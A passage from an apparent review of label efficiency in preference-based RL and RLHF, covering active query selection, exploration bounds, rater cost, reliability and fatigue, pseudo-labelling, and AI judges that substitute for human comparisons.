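Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested picking the pair with the highest variance, the rule that Asghari and colleagues later used. It did very well at first but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla's team suggests that the rule uses labels to reduce uncertainty about responses that there is already good reason to reject.

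The same rule may have worked well in 2026 because the language model changed during training. In the earlier study, all the candidates came from an unchanged model, so weak responses kept appearing. In the later one, the policy improved after every batch and produced better candidates. This explanation would fit Hu and colleagues' results with recent robot clips. Asghari and colleagues do not report a comparison with double Thompson sampling, which might have saved even more labels.

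The earlier results also give a reason to doubt the projection. All the win-rate curves appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the reward model. That model was a small network on top of a frozen language model, whereas the 2026 method also trained the underlying network. This may delay the levelling off, but the projection assumes a curve that always approaches 100%, so it cannot account for win rates that level off below that.

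### Letting the model label easy pairs

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, skip questions to which the model seems to know the answer. Their method, ADPO, is a version of DPO. The policy calculates how much better it considers one response than the other. If the gap is below 1.5, the method uses the rater's label. If it is larger, the method trains on the policy's own prediction instead. (The printed formula has these two cases the wrong way round, but the text and the results fit this version.)

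They tested ADPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with a dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs. The table shows average scores on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Method | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, full dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without its own labels | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

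ADPO scored higher than DPO with about half the labels. The advantage came from training on the policy's own predictions, not from the choice of pairs. When Ji and colleagues left out the confident pairs without training on those predictions, the method did slightly worse than ordinary DPO with a similar number of labels.

The tests are also a poor measure of how many labels a method needs. DPO gained only 0.06 points from its last 26,000 labels, so almost any method that stopped early would seem efficient. ADPO's lead over DPO depends on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. ADPO scored 3.6 points higher on that test but averaged 0.3 points lower on the other five.

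### Choosing prompts as well as responses

The methods of Asghari and Dwaracherla take the prompts as given, but a system can also choose which prompts to ask about. *CoAct* (2026) describes a two-stage rule by Muldrew and colleagues (2024). The first stage keeps the prompts for which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that its probability is spread most widely over possible responses. The policy then generates a pair of responses to each of these prompts, and the second stage keeps the pairs for which its prediction of the better response is least certain. Filtering the prompts first avoids generating pairs for all of them.

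*Random Is Hard to Beat* uses online DPO to compare a similar two-stage rule with random choice at the same number of labels. As its title suggests, random choice is a strong baseline.

This need not contradict the Google DeepMind results. Online DPO has no separate reward model, and the two-stage rule relies on the policy's own uncertainty, whereas Asghari and colleagues use 100 heads designed to give different predictions for unfamiliar responses. A policy's uncertainty can be high simply because a prompt has many good answers, as with a request for a poem, and a label on such a prompt may improve the policy little.

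### What exploration theory guarantees

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* proves that a common way to make a policy explore can fail badly. "Optimistic" methods favour reward functions that fit the labels and under which the best policy would do much better than a fixed reference policy, so the policy tries responses that might be very good. These methods can fail because a comparison reveals only the difference between two responses.

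Suppose there are three responses, a good one with a reward of 1 and two bad ones with a reward of 0. The reference policy mostly gives the good response, but the first comparison is between the two bad ones. That label doesn't show how either compares with the good response, so at least one bad response gets a far higher optimistic estimate than the good one. The policy then concentrates on the bad responses, so later comparisons are also between those two and never correct the mistake.

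The paper proves that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least half a point below the best achievable result for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds. Here r_max is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. With β = 0.02, a value the paper cites from InstructGPT, it is more than 10^21 rounds.

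Always comparing the current policy's responses with the starting policy's can also fail if the starting policy is so poor that nearly every comparison is lopsided. The paper's own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measures optimism relative to a policy that improves over time.

Over T rounds, the total shortfall of this algorithm grows as

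T^((β+1)/(β+2))

The other quantities in the bound, including r_max, enter only as powers, so the bound has no exponential term. Dividing by T gives an average shortfall that shrinks as T^(−1/(β+2)). Reaching an average shortfall of δ therefore takes on the order of 1/δ^(β+2) labels. For δ = 0.1, ignoring constants, this is 100 labels when β = 0 and 1,000 when β = 1. The result assumes that the starting policy does not strongly favour responses that people clearly dislike.

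Ji and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method needs at most on the order of d²/Δ² labels, however many rounds it runs. Here d is the number of known features, and Δ is the smallest gap in score between the best response to a prompt and any worse one. If the best response to one prompt beats the next best by only 0.01 points, 1/Δ² is at least 10,000. The proof does not cover ADPO, the version they tested on a language model.

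Neither guarantee gives a useful label count for text. The guarantee for the algorithm that compares successive policies covers only a problem with no prompts and a fixed list of A responses, and its bound contains A². With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token responses. The proof treats each one as a separate item, so a label on one response provides no information about another that differs by a single word.

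## What does labelling ask of human raters?

Raters' workload depends on how long and difficult each comparison is, as well as how many they make. A rater can compare two short clips of a robot in a few seconds, but may need several minutes to read two long answers. The comparisons that would improve a reward model most may also be the hardest to judge, so collecting a tenth as many labels may take more than a tenth of the work.

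### Time and money per label

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours, or 3.6 seconds each, and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Training the policy took about a day on a rented machine and cost about $25. Because the two costs were similar, they argued that reducing the number of labels further already brought diminishing returns.

The $36 covers only the time spent answering. For Atari, contractors also had to play the game for five minutes before labelling. They signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and sometimes had to wait because the system had run out of clips.

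Text usually takes much longer to label. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked raters to compare two long answers to a deliberately difficult question about a document. Each comparison took about seven minutes (419 seconds). For *PlaylistEval* (2026), three raters each judged 152 pairs of answers about very long videos. If the reported 87 hours of work cover only those 456 ratings, each rating averaged about 11 minutes, which is at the top of the reported median range of 7 to 11 minutes. Pay averaged $8.23 an hour.

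Experts can be faster, but their time costs more. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers compare legal documents written by a language model, and the median comparison took 1.9 minutes. They valued the lawyers' time at $125 an hour, or $1,000 an hour for those at two large firms, so a comparison was worth about $4 or $32. The lawyers at the large firms worked for free, so these figures estimate the value of the time rather than wages.

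Code comparisons in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) took about 40 seconds each, and raters earned €14 an hour. Labels for the mixed chatbot data in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) each took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Some of those raters were unpaid co-authors, so a fully paid project might cost more.

Offline training in Asghari and colleagues' experiments used 200,000 simulated labels. The table shows what that many human labels would require at each of these rates:

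| What raters compare | Time per label | Pay or price | Total time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari clips, 2017 | 3.6 seconds | $7.25 an hour | 200 hours | $1,450 |
| Code | 40 seconds | €14 an hour | 2,200 hours | €31,000 |
| Mixed chatbot answers | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10–0.70 a label | 560–16,700 hours | $20,000–140,000 |
| Legal documents | 1.9 minutes | $125–1,000 an hour | 6,400 hours | $800,000–6.4 million |
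| Long answers about a document | 7 minutes | not reported | 23,300 hours | – |
| Answers about long videos | 11 minutes | $8.23 an hour | 38,200 hours | $314,000 |

A full-time rater works about 2,000 hours a year, so labelling the long answers would take one person almost 12 years. The Skywork team had fewer than 20 raters, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that pace, 200,000 labels would take 67 to 100 weeks.

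Real totals could be higher than those in the table. The lawyers also scored documents against checklists, which took a median of 4.7 minutes, and their average over both kinds of task was 4.8 minutes. The average could only be that high if some judgements took far longer than the median. The table also omits hiring, training, the labelling company's fee and the cost of discarded labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a person, the researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements, for reasons such as failed attention checks. At that rate, 200,000 usable labels would require about 237,000 judgements.

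### Fewer but harder questions

Suppose random choice needs n labels that take t seconds each, and a more selective method needs n′ labels that take t′ seconds each. The selective method reduces human time by a factor of

(n / n′) × (t / t′)

A method that needs a tenth as many labels cuts raters' working time to a fifth if each label takes twice as long, and saves no time if each takes ten times as long. Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold reduction in labels, but this doesn't measure human time because their simulated rater answers questions without reading anything.

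Whether the selected comparisons take raters longer depends on why the reward model is uncertain. In Asghari and colleagues' example, the reward heads disagreed about whether "positive" or "Neutral" was the right answer, but a person who had read the passage could probably choose easily. Two answers of nearly equal quality are hard for both the model and a person to rank. The Skywork team found many such pairs in public data. In some, the user's question was vague and both answers asked for clarification in slightly different words.

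In control tasks, uncertain pairs may contain clips that look alike, as Hejna and Sadigh's user found with two almost identical arm positions. For text, a rule that selects responses with large differences between them may favour long ones, because they can differ in more ways, and this gives the rater more to read for each label.

How raters are paid determines who bears the extra cost of harder comparisons. At €14 an hour and 90 pairs an hour, a code comparison costs about €0.16. If the employer pays by the hour, harder comparisons raise its costs. If it pays €0.16 per label instead and the comparisons take twice as long, the rater earns about €7 an hour.

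### Making comparisons easier

Shorter clips don't always save raters time. Christiano and colleagues found that raters took a while to understand what was happening even in a very short clip, while for longer clips the time needed grew roughly linearly with clip length. They tried to use the shortest clips in that linear range, since cutting them further would have removed information without saving much time. On the robotics tasks, raters judged short clips nearly as fast as single frames, and single frames would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same results. In Atari, longer clips were often easier to judge because they gave more context.

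The researchers also removed the penalties for large torques, or turning forces in the joints, from the original robotics rewards, because raters can't see torques in a video. Under their instructions for the one-legged robot, moving to the right mattered most, and raters were to use height to choose between clips that were about equal on that.

Pointing out the differences between texts helps raters. The PlaylistEval interface, for example, underlined the words that differed between two answers. The Skywork team prioritised questions that language models had classed as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded pairs when a rater could not choose between the answers. This selection saves time, but it leaves fewer labels on matters of taste, where a reward model may need human judgement most.

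Another approach gets more information from text the rater has already read. CH-Wang and colleagues asked raters to mark passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons from a list before choosing the better answer. This took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than the comparison alone. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version formed a training pair with the previous one. On average, one human comparison produced about ten training pairs.

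Human judges preferred the model trained on these rewrites to one trained on ordinary comparisons. Their Elo scores were 1634 and 1465, which on the usual scale means the first model would be preferred about 73% of the time. But nobody checked that every rewrite was an improvement. The model trained on rewrites had also first learned to imitate the finished versions, so the pairs may not explain the whole gain.

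Asking for reasons can also slow raters down. In the code study, raters judged about 90 pairs an hour when they gave only a numerical preference, but about 6 an hour when they also had to explain their choice. Giving reasons added little work for CH-Wang and colleagues' raters, probably because they already spent seven minutes on each comparison and could tick most of their reasons.

### Human labels compared with simulated ones

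Experiments with simulated raters can underestimate how many labels people would need to provide. On most of the 2017 robotics tasks, the 700 human labels were as useful as 350 to 700 simulated labels.

Ant, the four-legged robot, was the exception, because human labels worked better than simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped the policy learn. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. Human labels can therefore do better than simulated ones when raters are told to favour behaviour that is a useful step towards the goal.

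On Atari, the 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones, so each human label was worth about 0.6 of a simulated label. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to the uneven pace of labelling, mistakes by contractors, and inconsistency between contractors who judged the same run.

If the same ratio held for language models, matching the 20,000 simulated labels in Asghari and colleagues' experiment would take about 33,000 human labels. The ratio for text could be quite different, because raters have to judge accuracy, tone and usefulness at once and may weigh them differently.

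### Simulated raters that make mistakes

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, designed simulated raters with some human weaknesses. Their formula extends the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(S(A) − S(B)))]

S = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t

Here r_t is the true reward at step t of a clip with H steps. A larger β makes the rater more consistent, while a γ below 1 makes the rater give less weight to the beginning of the clip. The benchmark has six raters:

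| Rater | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always prefers the clip with the higher true reward |
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley–Terry model, with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Refuses to compare two clips that both have very low rewards |
| Tying | Calls a tie if the two rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the clip, with γ = 0.9 |

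The short-sighted rater gives the last ten steps of a 50-step clip about 65% of the weight. The thresholds for skips and ties are 10% of the average total reward of clips from the current policy, so they rise as the policy improves. If that average is 30, the tying rater calls a tie when the two clips' rewards differ by less than 3, and the skipping rater skips the pair when both rewards are below 3.

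Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and a PPO version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying raters, but often did poorly with the mistaken and noisy raters. Lee and colleagues drew no separate conclusion about the short-sighted rater.

A 10% error rate may sound small, but it removes almost half of the information in a label. If both answers are equally likely in advance, a label with error rate e carries at most

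1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. This is 1 bit when there are no errors and 0.53 bits when e is 10%. Lee and colleagues also tried training the reward model as if each answer were only 95% certain, which limits the influence of any single mistake. This brought only marginal gains on the two-legged walking task. The noisy rater caused problems even though it follows the same Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes, so having the right model of the noise was not enough.

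On the four-legged walking task, both methods did better with the raters that tied or skipped than with the perfect rater. A likely reason is that the perfect rater must pick a winner even when the difference is trivial, and the reward model then learns from that answer as if it were a clear preference. A tie instead brings the two scores closer together.

Rating scales for text differ in whether they allow ties. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, used in early work at Anthropic, that forces a choice. The eight-point scale also recorded how strong the preference was, but the researchers kept only which response the rater preferred when they trained the reward model.

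In the B-Pref experiments on the four-legged task, choosing pairs by uncertainty led to more ties than random choice but also to better policies, so a label can be useful even when it is a tie. However, a tie may be the answer that takes a human rater the most effort, since deciding that neither response is better can take several readings.

Lee and colleagues also compared constant, falling and rising numbers of questions per session. The schedule made no big difference on most tasks, so a project could give its raters a steady workload with little loss. But each simulated rater has only one weakness, and the one that makes mistakes is as likely to misjudge an easy pair as a hard one. People probably err more often on close pairs, where mistakes do less harm than on obvious ones.

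### How often do people agree?

People often disagree with their own earlier answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their first choices. They chose the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons.

Suppose a rater has a settled preference and reports it correctly with probability q each time. The two answers then match with probability

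q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. The rater would then be wrong 20% of the time, twice as often as B-Pref's mistaken rater, and each label would carry at most 0.28 bits of information. With 75 comparisons, the 68% has a standard error of at least 5 points. "Slightly better" answers were less stable than "much better" ones, so the researchers used only the clear preferences to test their models.

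Some of these changes may not be mistakes. Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people often form a preference while answering, rather than report one they already had. Repeating the question would not remove that uncertainty, because there may be no settled preference to find.

Agreement between raters depends heavily on the task. CH-Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

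κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If raters choose each side half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.47 means two raters agree about 74% of the time. PlaylistEval reports 0.781 on a similar measure, or about 89% agreement under the same assumption. Agreement was probably higher there because the researchers designed each pair to have a better answer. When people relabelled the Skywork data without AI tools, they matched the original human labels on 81% of objective questions and 76% of subjective ones.

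Measured agreement between raters can depend on how ties are treated. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two human raters comparing research ideas gave the same answer in 44% of cases but preferred opposite ideas in 10%. In the remaining 46%, one rater called a tie and the other didn't. Forcing these raters to choose would have turned many ties into apparent disagreements or chance agreements.

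Combining many unreliable answers can still produce a reliable ranking. Yang and colleagues had a language model write each legal document at three levels of quality. Lawyers preferred the version intended to be better in 66.9% of comparisons and agreed with the majority of other lawyers in 66.2%. They usually saw different versions of the documents, so the second figure measures agreement about quality levels. Combining about 17 answers for each pair of levels in each task produced a ranking close to the intended one, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

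When the lawyers used checklists instead, they gave the better document the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and the average rank correlation was 0.15. Checklists also took more than twice as long. These results support using comparisons rather than scores, even with experts, although a better checklist might have improved the results.

### Fatigue, haste and shared errors

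Long sessions can make labels less reliable. In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), people who labelled conversations began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts over several batches. At first, they gave the same label an average of 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row. By the sixth and seventh batches, the average was 1.7 to 1.9. The rise was clearest for two of the three, and agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches.

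Neither study used comparisons, but a similar check would be easy to run on them. If the better response appears on the left or right at random, and there are no ties, a careful rater's runs of same-side answers should average two. Much longer runs would suggest the rater had stopped reading.

Fatigue limits the number of labels much more when each one takes a long time. At the 2017 pace, a rater could label about 1,000 pairs of clips in the first hour. With CH-Wang and colleagues' long answers, a rater would produce about nine labels in the same time.

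Raters may also save effort by using shortcuts. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers were fast partly because they favoured longer documents. To test this, they collected 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which document was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better documents. This need not all be bias, because careful legal work often takes more words. Lambert describes another shortcut, in which raters give too much weight to the beginning of a response.

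None of these studies varied the time limit for the same comparisons, so they do not measure the effect of time pressure. In Xing's theory, halving a rater's attention quadruples the number of labels needed. If this holds and attention falls in proportion to time, giving raters half as long for each comparison would double the total labelling time.

Hiring more people would not correct mistakes that they all share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions could change what raters prefer. For example, distressed raters might favour responses that offer immediate emotional support. Random changes would average out over many labels, but if most raters worked under the same strain, their answers could shift in the same direction and the reward model would learn that shift.

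Even without a consistent shift, shared conditions reduce the value of extra raters. If the errors in n labels have a correlation of ρ with one another, the labels are worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 100 labels and a correlation of 0.05, this is about 17. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their idea as a hypothesis and have not measured the effect. Standard checks of agreement might miss it, because raters who share a bias agree with one another.

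### Pay and working conditions

The hourly rates in these studies come from academic research projects, so they are poor evidence of what commercial raters earn. PlaylistEval's $8.23 an hour was about a dollar above the US federal minimum wage. The code study paid €14 an hour for the main work and €28 an hour for a 15-minute qualifying test. Lambert's figure of about $500,000 for a smaller commercial contract is what the buyer pays, and he does not say how much of that goes to the raters.

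According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular language models. He argues that this raises questions about who these workers are and how their workplace affects their answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that raters often work as contractors or through crowdwork platforms.

Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, in which workers classify harmful material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found less direct evidence about people who compare responses. The two groups may overlap, because workers can move between these tasks within the same labelling company. Comparing responses can itself expose raters to harmful text, for example when they judge which of two answers to a dangerous request is less harmful.

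Outside researchers can seldom use public preference data to test whether working conditions affect the labels. The datasets usually contain prompts, responses and choices, and often the time of each answer. They rarely record how long a rater had been working, what they had read earlier, or whether they had breaks and support. Labelling companies and the developers who hire them would have to release such records before anyone could run this test.

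## What can stand in for human comparisons?

Every substitute for human comparisons still depends on some human judgement. A reward model can label new pairs only after it has learned from human labels. An AI judge follows instructions that a person wrote, and people have to check its answers. Substitutes reduce the human work per label, and they differ mainly in which errors end up in the labels.

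### Stretching existing labels

The policy's stored behaviour contains far more pairs of clips than anyone could judge. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, let the reward model label some of them, a technique called pseudo-labelling. The reward model predicts which clip a rater would prefer. If its probability for that clip is above a threshold τ, the method treats the prediction as a label, and otherwise it ignores the pair. The reward model then trains on

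loss = L(human labels) + λ L(pseudo-labels above τ)

where L is the usual cross-entropy loss and λ is the weight of the pseudo-labels, which was 1 in the experiments. The threshold was 0.99 on most tasks and 0.999 on the others. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these correspond to score gaps of 4.6 and 6.9. On Walker-walk, thresholds from 0.97 to 0.999 worked about equally well, but 0.95 gave worse results.

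SURF also uses temporal cropping, which cuts a shorter stretch from each of the two clips. The two stretches have the same length but can start at different points. SURF keeps the original label because a rater would probably give the same answer for slightly shifted clips. The extra clips in Hu and colleagues' method rely on the same assumption.

Cropping can make a label wrong when a single moment decided the comparison. Suppose a robot falls at step 48 of a 50-step clip, and the method keeps 40 consecutive steps. Eight of the 11 possible crops leave out the fall, and each would teach the reward model that the rater disliked a steady walk.

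With 400 labels, SURF matched a policy trained on the true reward at opening a window, whereas PEBBLE had needed 2,500. On Walker-walk, pseudo-labelling and cropping each helped and worked best together. The gain was largest with 50 or 100 labels. These results came from a simulated rater that never made mistakes. In later tests by Hu and colleagues, SURF averaged lower than PEBBLE on six of the nine tasks, so the saving in labels is not dependable.

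### When the reward model is confidently wrong

A pseudo-label always pushes the reward model further toward the answer it already favours. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.99. Each pseudo-label then pushes it toward that answer in proportion to 0.01, while a human label for the right answer would push it back in proportion to 0.99, so one human label would outweigh about 99 pseudo-labels.

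Human labels may never correct a mistake that all the models share, because Park and colleagues chose comparisons for people to label by how much the models in an ensemble disagreed. If every early label favoured the faster robot, pseudo-labels could increase the models' confidence that a reckless sprint is better than a steady walk, and the policy would learn to sprint.

A higher confidence threshold for pseudo-labels excludes doubtful predictions but not confident errors. It also leaves mostly easy pairs. *CUDA* (Kang, Jeong and Yun) criticises existing methods for neglecting diversity and mainly labelling pairs with extreme differences. If a predicted probability of 99% is accurate, a rater's answer would provide only about 0.08 bits of information on average, so the pseudo-label replaces a question that there was little reason to ask.

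*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a reward model for text could improve by retraining on the labels that best matched its own predictions. Its first labels came from the language model GPT-4o. After five rounds without human labels, its accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% on dialogues and from 74.7% to 75.2% on summaries. When each round added new human labels for about 1% of the data, accuracy reached 87.7% and 83.7%. Ji and colleagues' language model gained only about half a point from its own confident predictions.

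### Richer answers

A rater can also rank several responses at once. Ranking K responses settles K(K−1)/2 pairs, so ranking four settles six. Six independent two-way choices could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of these are consistent rankings, because if A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. The ranking therefore carries at most log₂(24), or about 4.6, bits rather than six. Ouyang and colleagues found that a reward model overfitted after one pass through the data when they shuffled such pairs together, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch.

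Whether ranking saves time depends on how long the items take to read. Let r be the time to read one response and j the time to decide between two. A separate comparison takes 2r + j and gives at most one bit. Sorting four responses takes up to five decisions, so the two methods give at most

1 / (2r + j) and 4.6 / (4r + 5j)

bits per minute. If r is one minute and j is half a minute, the comparison gives 0.4 bits per minute and the ranking gives 0.7. If reading takes nearly all the time, ranking is about 2.3 times as efficient. If decisions take nearly all of it, ranking is slightly less efficient. The calculation ignores the effort of remembering four long answers.

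In theory, ratings can carry even more information, up to 2.3 bits per item on a five-point scale, or 4.6 for two items, but only if people use the scale consistently. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study were faster and more accurate with comparisons than with checklists. If each is treated as a two-way answer with the lawyers' error rate, a comparison carries about 0.08 bits and a pair of checklist scores about 0.005. Because comparisons were also faster, they gave roughly 40 times as much information per minute as checklists.

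Inconsistency between people matters less when a single model gives the ratings. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gets ratings of robot behaviour from a model that can interpret both images and text. It reports that ratings use the model's feedback more efficiently than comparisons do. The tests included a real robot arm.

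Written criticism added little to the workload of CH-Wang and colleagues' raters, but in the code study an explanation would have to be as useful as about 15 comparisons to justify the time it took. The training pairs that CH-Wang and colleagues derived from a single comparison also share one person's judgement, so ten of them are less useful than ten separate answers.

### AI judges during training

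People cannot answer questions at every training step, but a language model can. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use one in a short loop:

1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. A separate language model, the judge, compares them in both orders, and the method averages the scores so that neither position has an advantage.
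3. The policy trains on the result with DPO or a similar loss, then writes new responses.

Each label is for responses the policy has just written, so the labels don't become outdated. The policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 steps, which took 256,000 comparisons. A person spending a minute on each comparison would need almost 4,300 hours.

Human raters compared the resulting policies with policies trained by DPO on human labels collected in advance:

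| Task | Preferred fresh AI labels | Tie | Preferred older human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

The exact percentages are consistent with samples of 91, 99 and 78 comparisons, or multiples of these. Even if the samples were that small, the differences are too large to be due to chance.

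The AI and human labels differed in both source and timing, so the results do not show that the AI judge understood people's preferences better than people did. In a further test on summaries, which helps to separate the two factors, fresh labels from a judge no larger than the policy were about as useful as older human labels. Raters gave the resulting policy's responses an average quality score of 3.41 out of 5, compared with 3.46 with DPO and 3.38 with ordinary RLHF when the policy was trained on older human labels. With a much larger judge, the average was 3.95.

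Guo and colleagues also trained a policy on new responses but replaced the judge with a reward model trained earlier on AI labels. When another language model compared the results, that policy won less than 30% of the time against the one trained with the judge directly. New responses are therefore not enough if the model that scores them is out of date.

The policies trained with the judge wrote longer responses, which raters often favour, but their responses were still better on average when compared with others of similar length. All the main experiments used the smallest version of PaLM 2 as the policy. The researchers note that better responses are harder to tell apart, so the benefit may differ for larger models.

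Here people contribute mainly by writing the judge's instructions. When the researchers told it to prefer "helpful and very short" responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. The human quality score also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26, barely above the starting model's 3.19. Changing the instructions is quicker than collecting human labels again, but a badly worded instruction affects every label as quickly as a good one.

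### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

Xu and colleagues combine AI and human labels by looking for the AI's likely mistakes. GPT-4o first labels every pair using written principles and a few examples. They then train a reward model on these labels and sort the pairs by how strongly the model agrees with them.

The method keeps an AI label when the reward model's prediction strongly agrees with it, and automatically reverses the label when the prediction strongly disagrees. People label the pairs next to the reversed ones, where the AI's accuracy is low but the reward model's predictions are less certain. The method then retrains the reward model on the most reliable AI labels and several copies of each human label, and repeats the process. Finally, the reward model labels the whole dataset.

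The researchers used human labels for 6% of the dialogue data and 7% of the summaries. They then trained policies with DPO and measured how often another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred their responses to the starting model's:

| Data and AI labeller | AI labels only | Some human labels, random pairs | Some human labels, chosen pairs | All human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, GPT-4o | 49.2% | 52.5% | 58.1% | 55.7% |
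| Summaries, GPT-4o | 59.2% | 59.8% | 62.3% | 60.2% |
| Summaries, GPT-4o mini | 56.4% | 57.5% | 62.4% | 60.2% |

AI labels were nearly as good as human ones for summaries but brought no improvement for dialogue. The same number of human labels helped much less when the pairs were chosen at random.

The 6–7% figure may be optimistic for ordinary raters. On dialogue, the final reward model matched 91.8% of the reference labels, which is higher than most rates of agreement between people, so those labels may be more consistent than the ones new raters would provide. The policies also did better with chosen pairs than with all human labels, which the researchers attribute to leaving out noisy pairs. Removing noisy pairs from the human data might help just as much.

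*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* uses a similar division of work but sends the cases where the reward model is uncertain to a stronger language model. This takes less compute than having the stronger model judge every case, but it adds no new information about what people want.

### AI judges of robot behaviour

A judge of robot behaviour has to work from images. One inexpensive option is an embedding model, which turns images and text into lists of numbers so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. Each frame is scored by its similarity to an instruction such as "open the door", and the clip with the higher total score is labelled as preferred. These scores are too coarse for precise tasks. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) used them alone to train a simulated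 robot arm, which had no meaningful success.

Their method, ROVED, sends doubtful pairs to an "oracle", a more reliable source of answers that can be a person or a large model. It measures doubt by how strongly the reward model disagrees with the embedding model's label:

disagreement = −log P(label)

The method keeps the label if the disagreement is small and reverses it if the disagreement exceeds 6.9, meaning the reward model gives the label a probability below 0.1%. Pairs in between can go to the oracle, up to 32 from each new batch of 128. The oracle's answers train both the reward model and a small adjustable part of the embedding model. Reversing labels carries the same risk as pseudo-labelling, because a reward model that is confident but wrong can overturn a correct label.

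ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle answers on most of its eight tasks. It needed 64% fewer for pressing a button, 67% fewer for sweeping an object into a hole and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. An embedding model already adjusted on one task helped with a related one, and in the best case 2,500 oracle answers were as effective as 25,000. These figures count oracle answers, so they do not measure how much time a person would save.

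The embedding model also needs updating as the policy changes. When Ghosh and colleagues left it unchanged, success rose at first and then fell. The same happened when they trained it only on the oracle's answers, because these were based on a weaker policy's behaviour. Adding a second training goal, predicting the robot's action from the images before and after it, kept performance stable without extra labels.

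A large vision-language model can also serve as the oracle. In tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro took about five seconds per question, no faster than the Atari contractors in 2017. At that rate, it would take about 28 hours to answer the 20,000 questions in one earlier method one after another, compared with three minutes for the embedding model. ROVED needed half as many questions to do as well or better.

### Errors that more labels do not remove

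An AI judge can make the same mistake consistently. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models favour longer answers, answers in first position and answers from models like themselves. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 45% of pairs, and an AI judge wrongly chooses it in another 10%. A million AI labels would give a very precise estimate of the judge's 55% rate, and the policy would learn to write more than people want.

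Comparing AI and human labels on the same pairs can reveal bias in the AI labels. In this example, 1,000 pairs labelled by both give an estimated bias of 10 points, with a standard error of about 0.9. Subtracting that bias from the AI result gives an estimate as precise as one from 2,750 human labels alone. The AI labels therefore make a given number of human labels more informative, but human labels are still needed to measure the bias.

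Xia and colleagues apply this correction to DPO:

corrected loss = loss on AI labels − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The average covers the pairs with both kinds of label, and w adjusts for any difference between the policies that wrote the two sets of responses. With N AI labels, n human labels and a rate of disagreement ν, the guaranteed shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to

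√(v/N) + √(vν/n)

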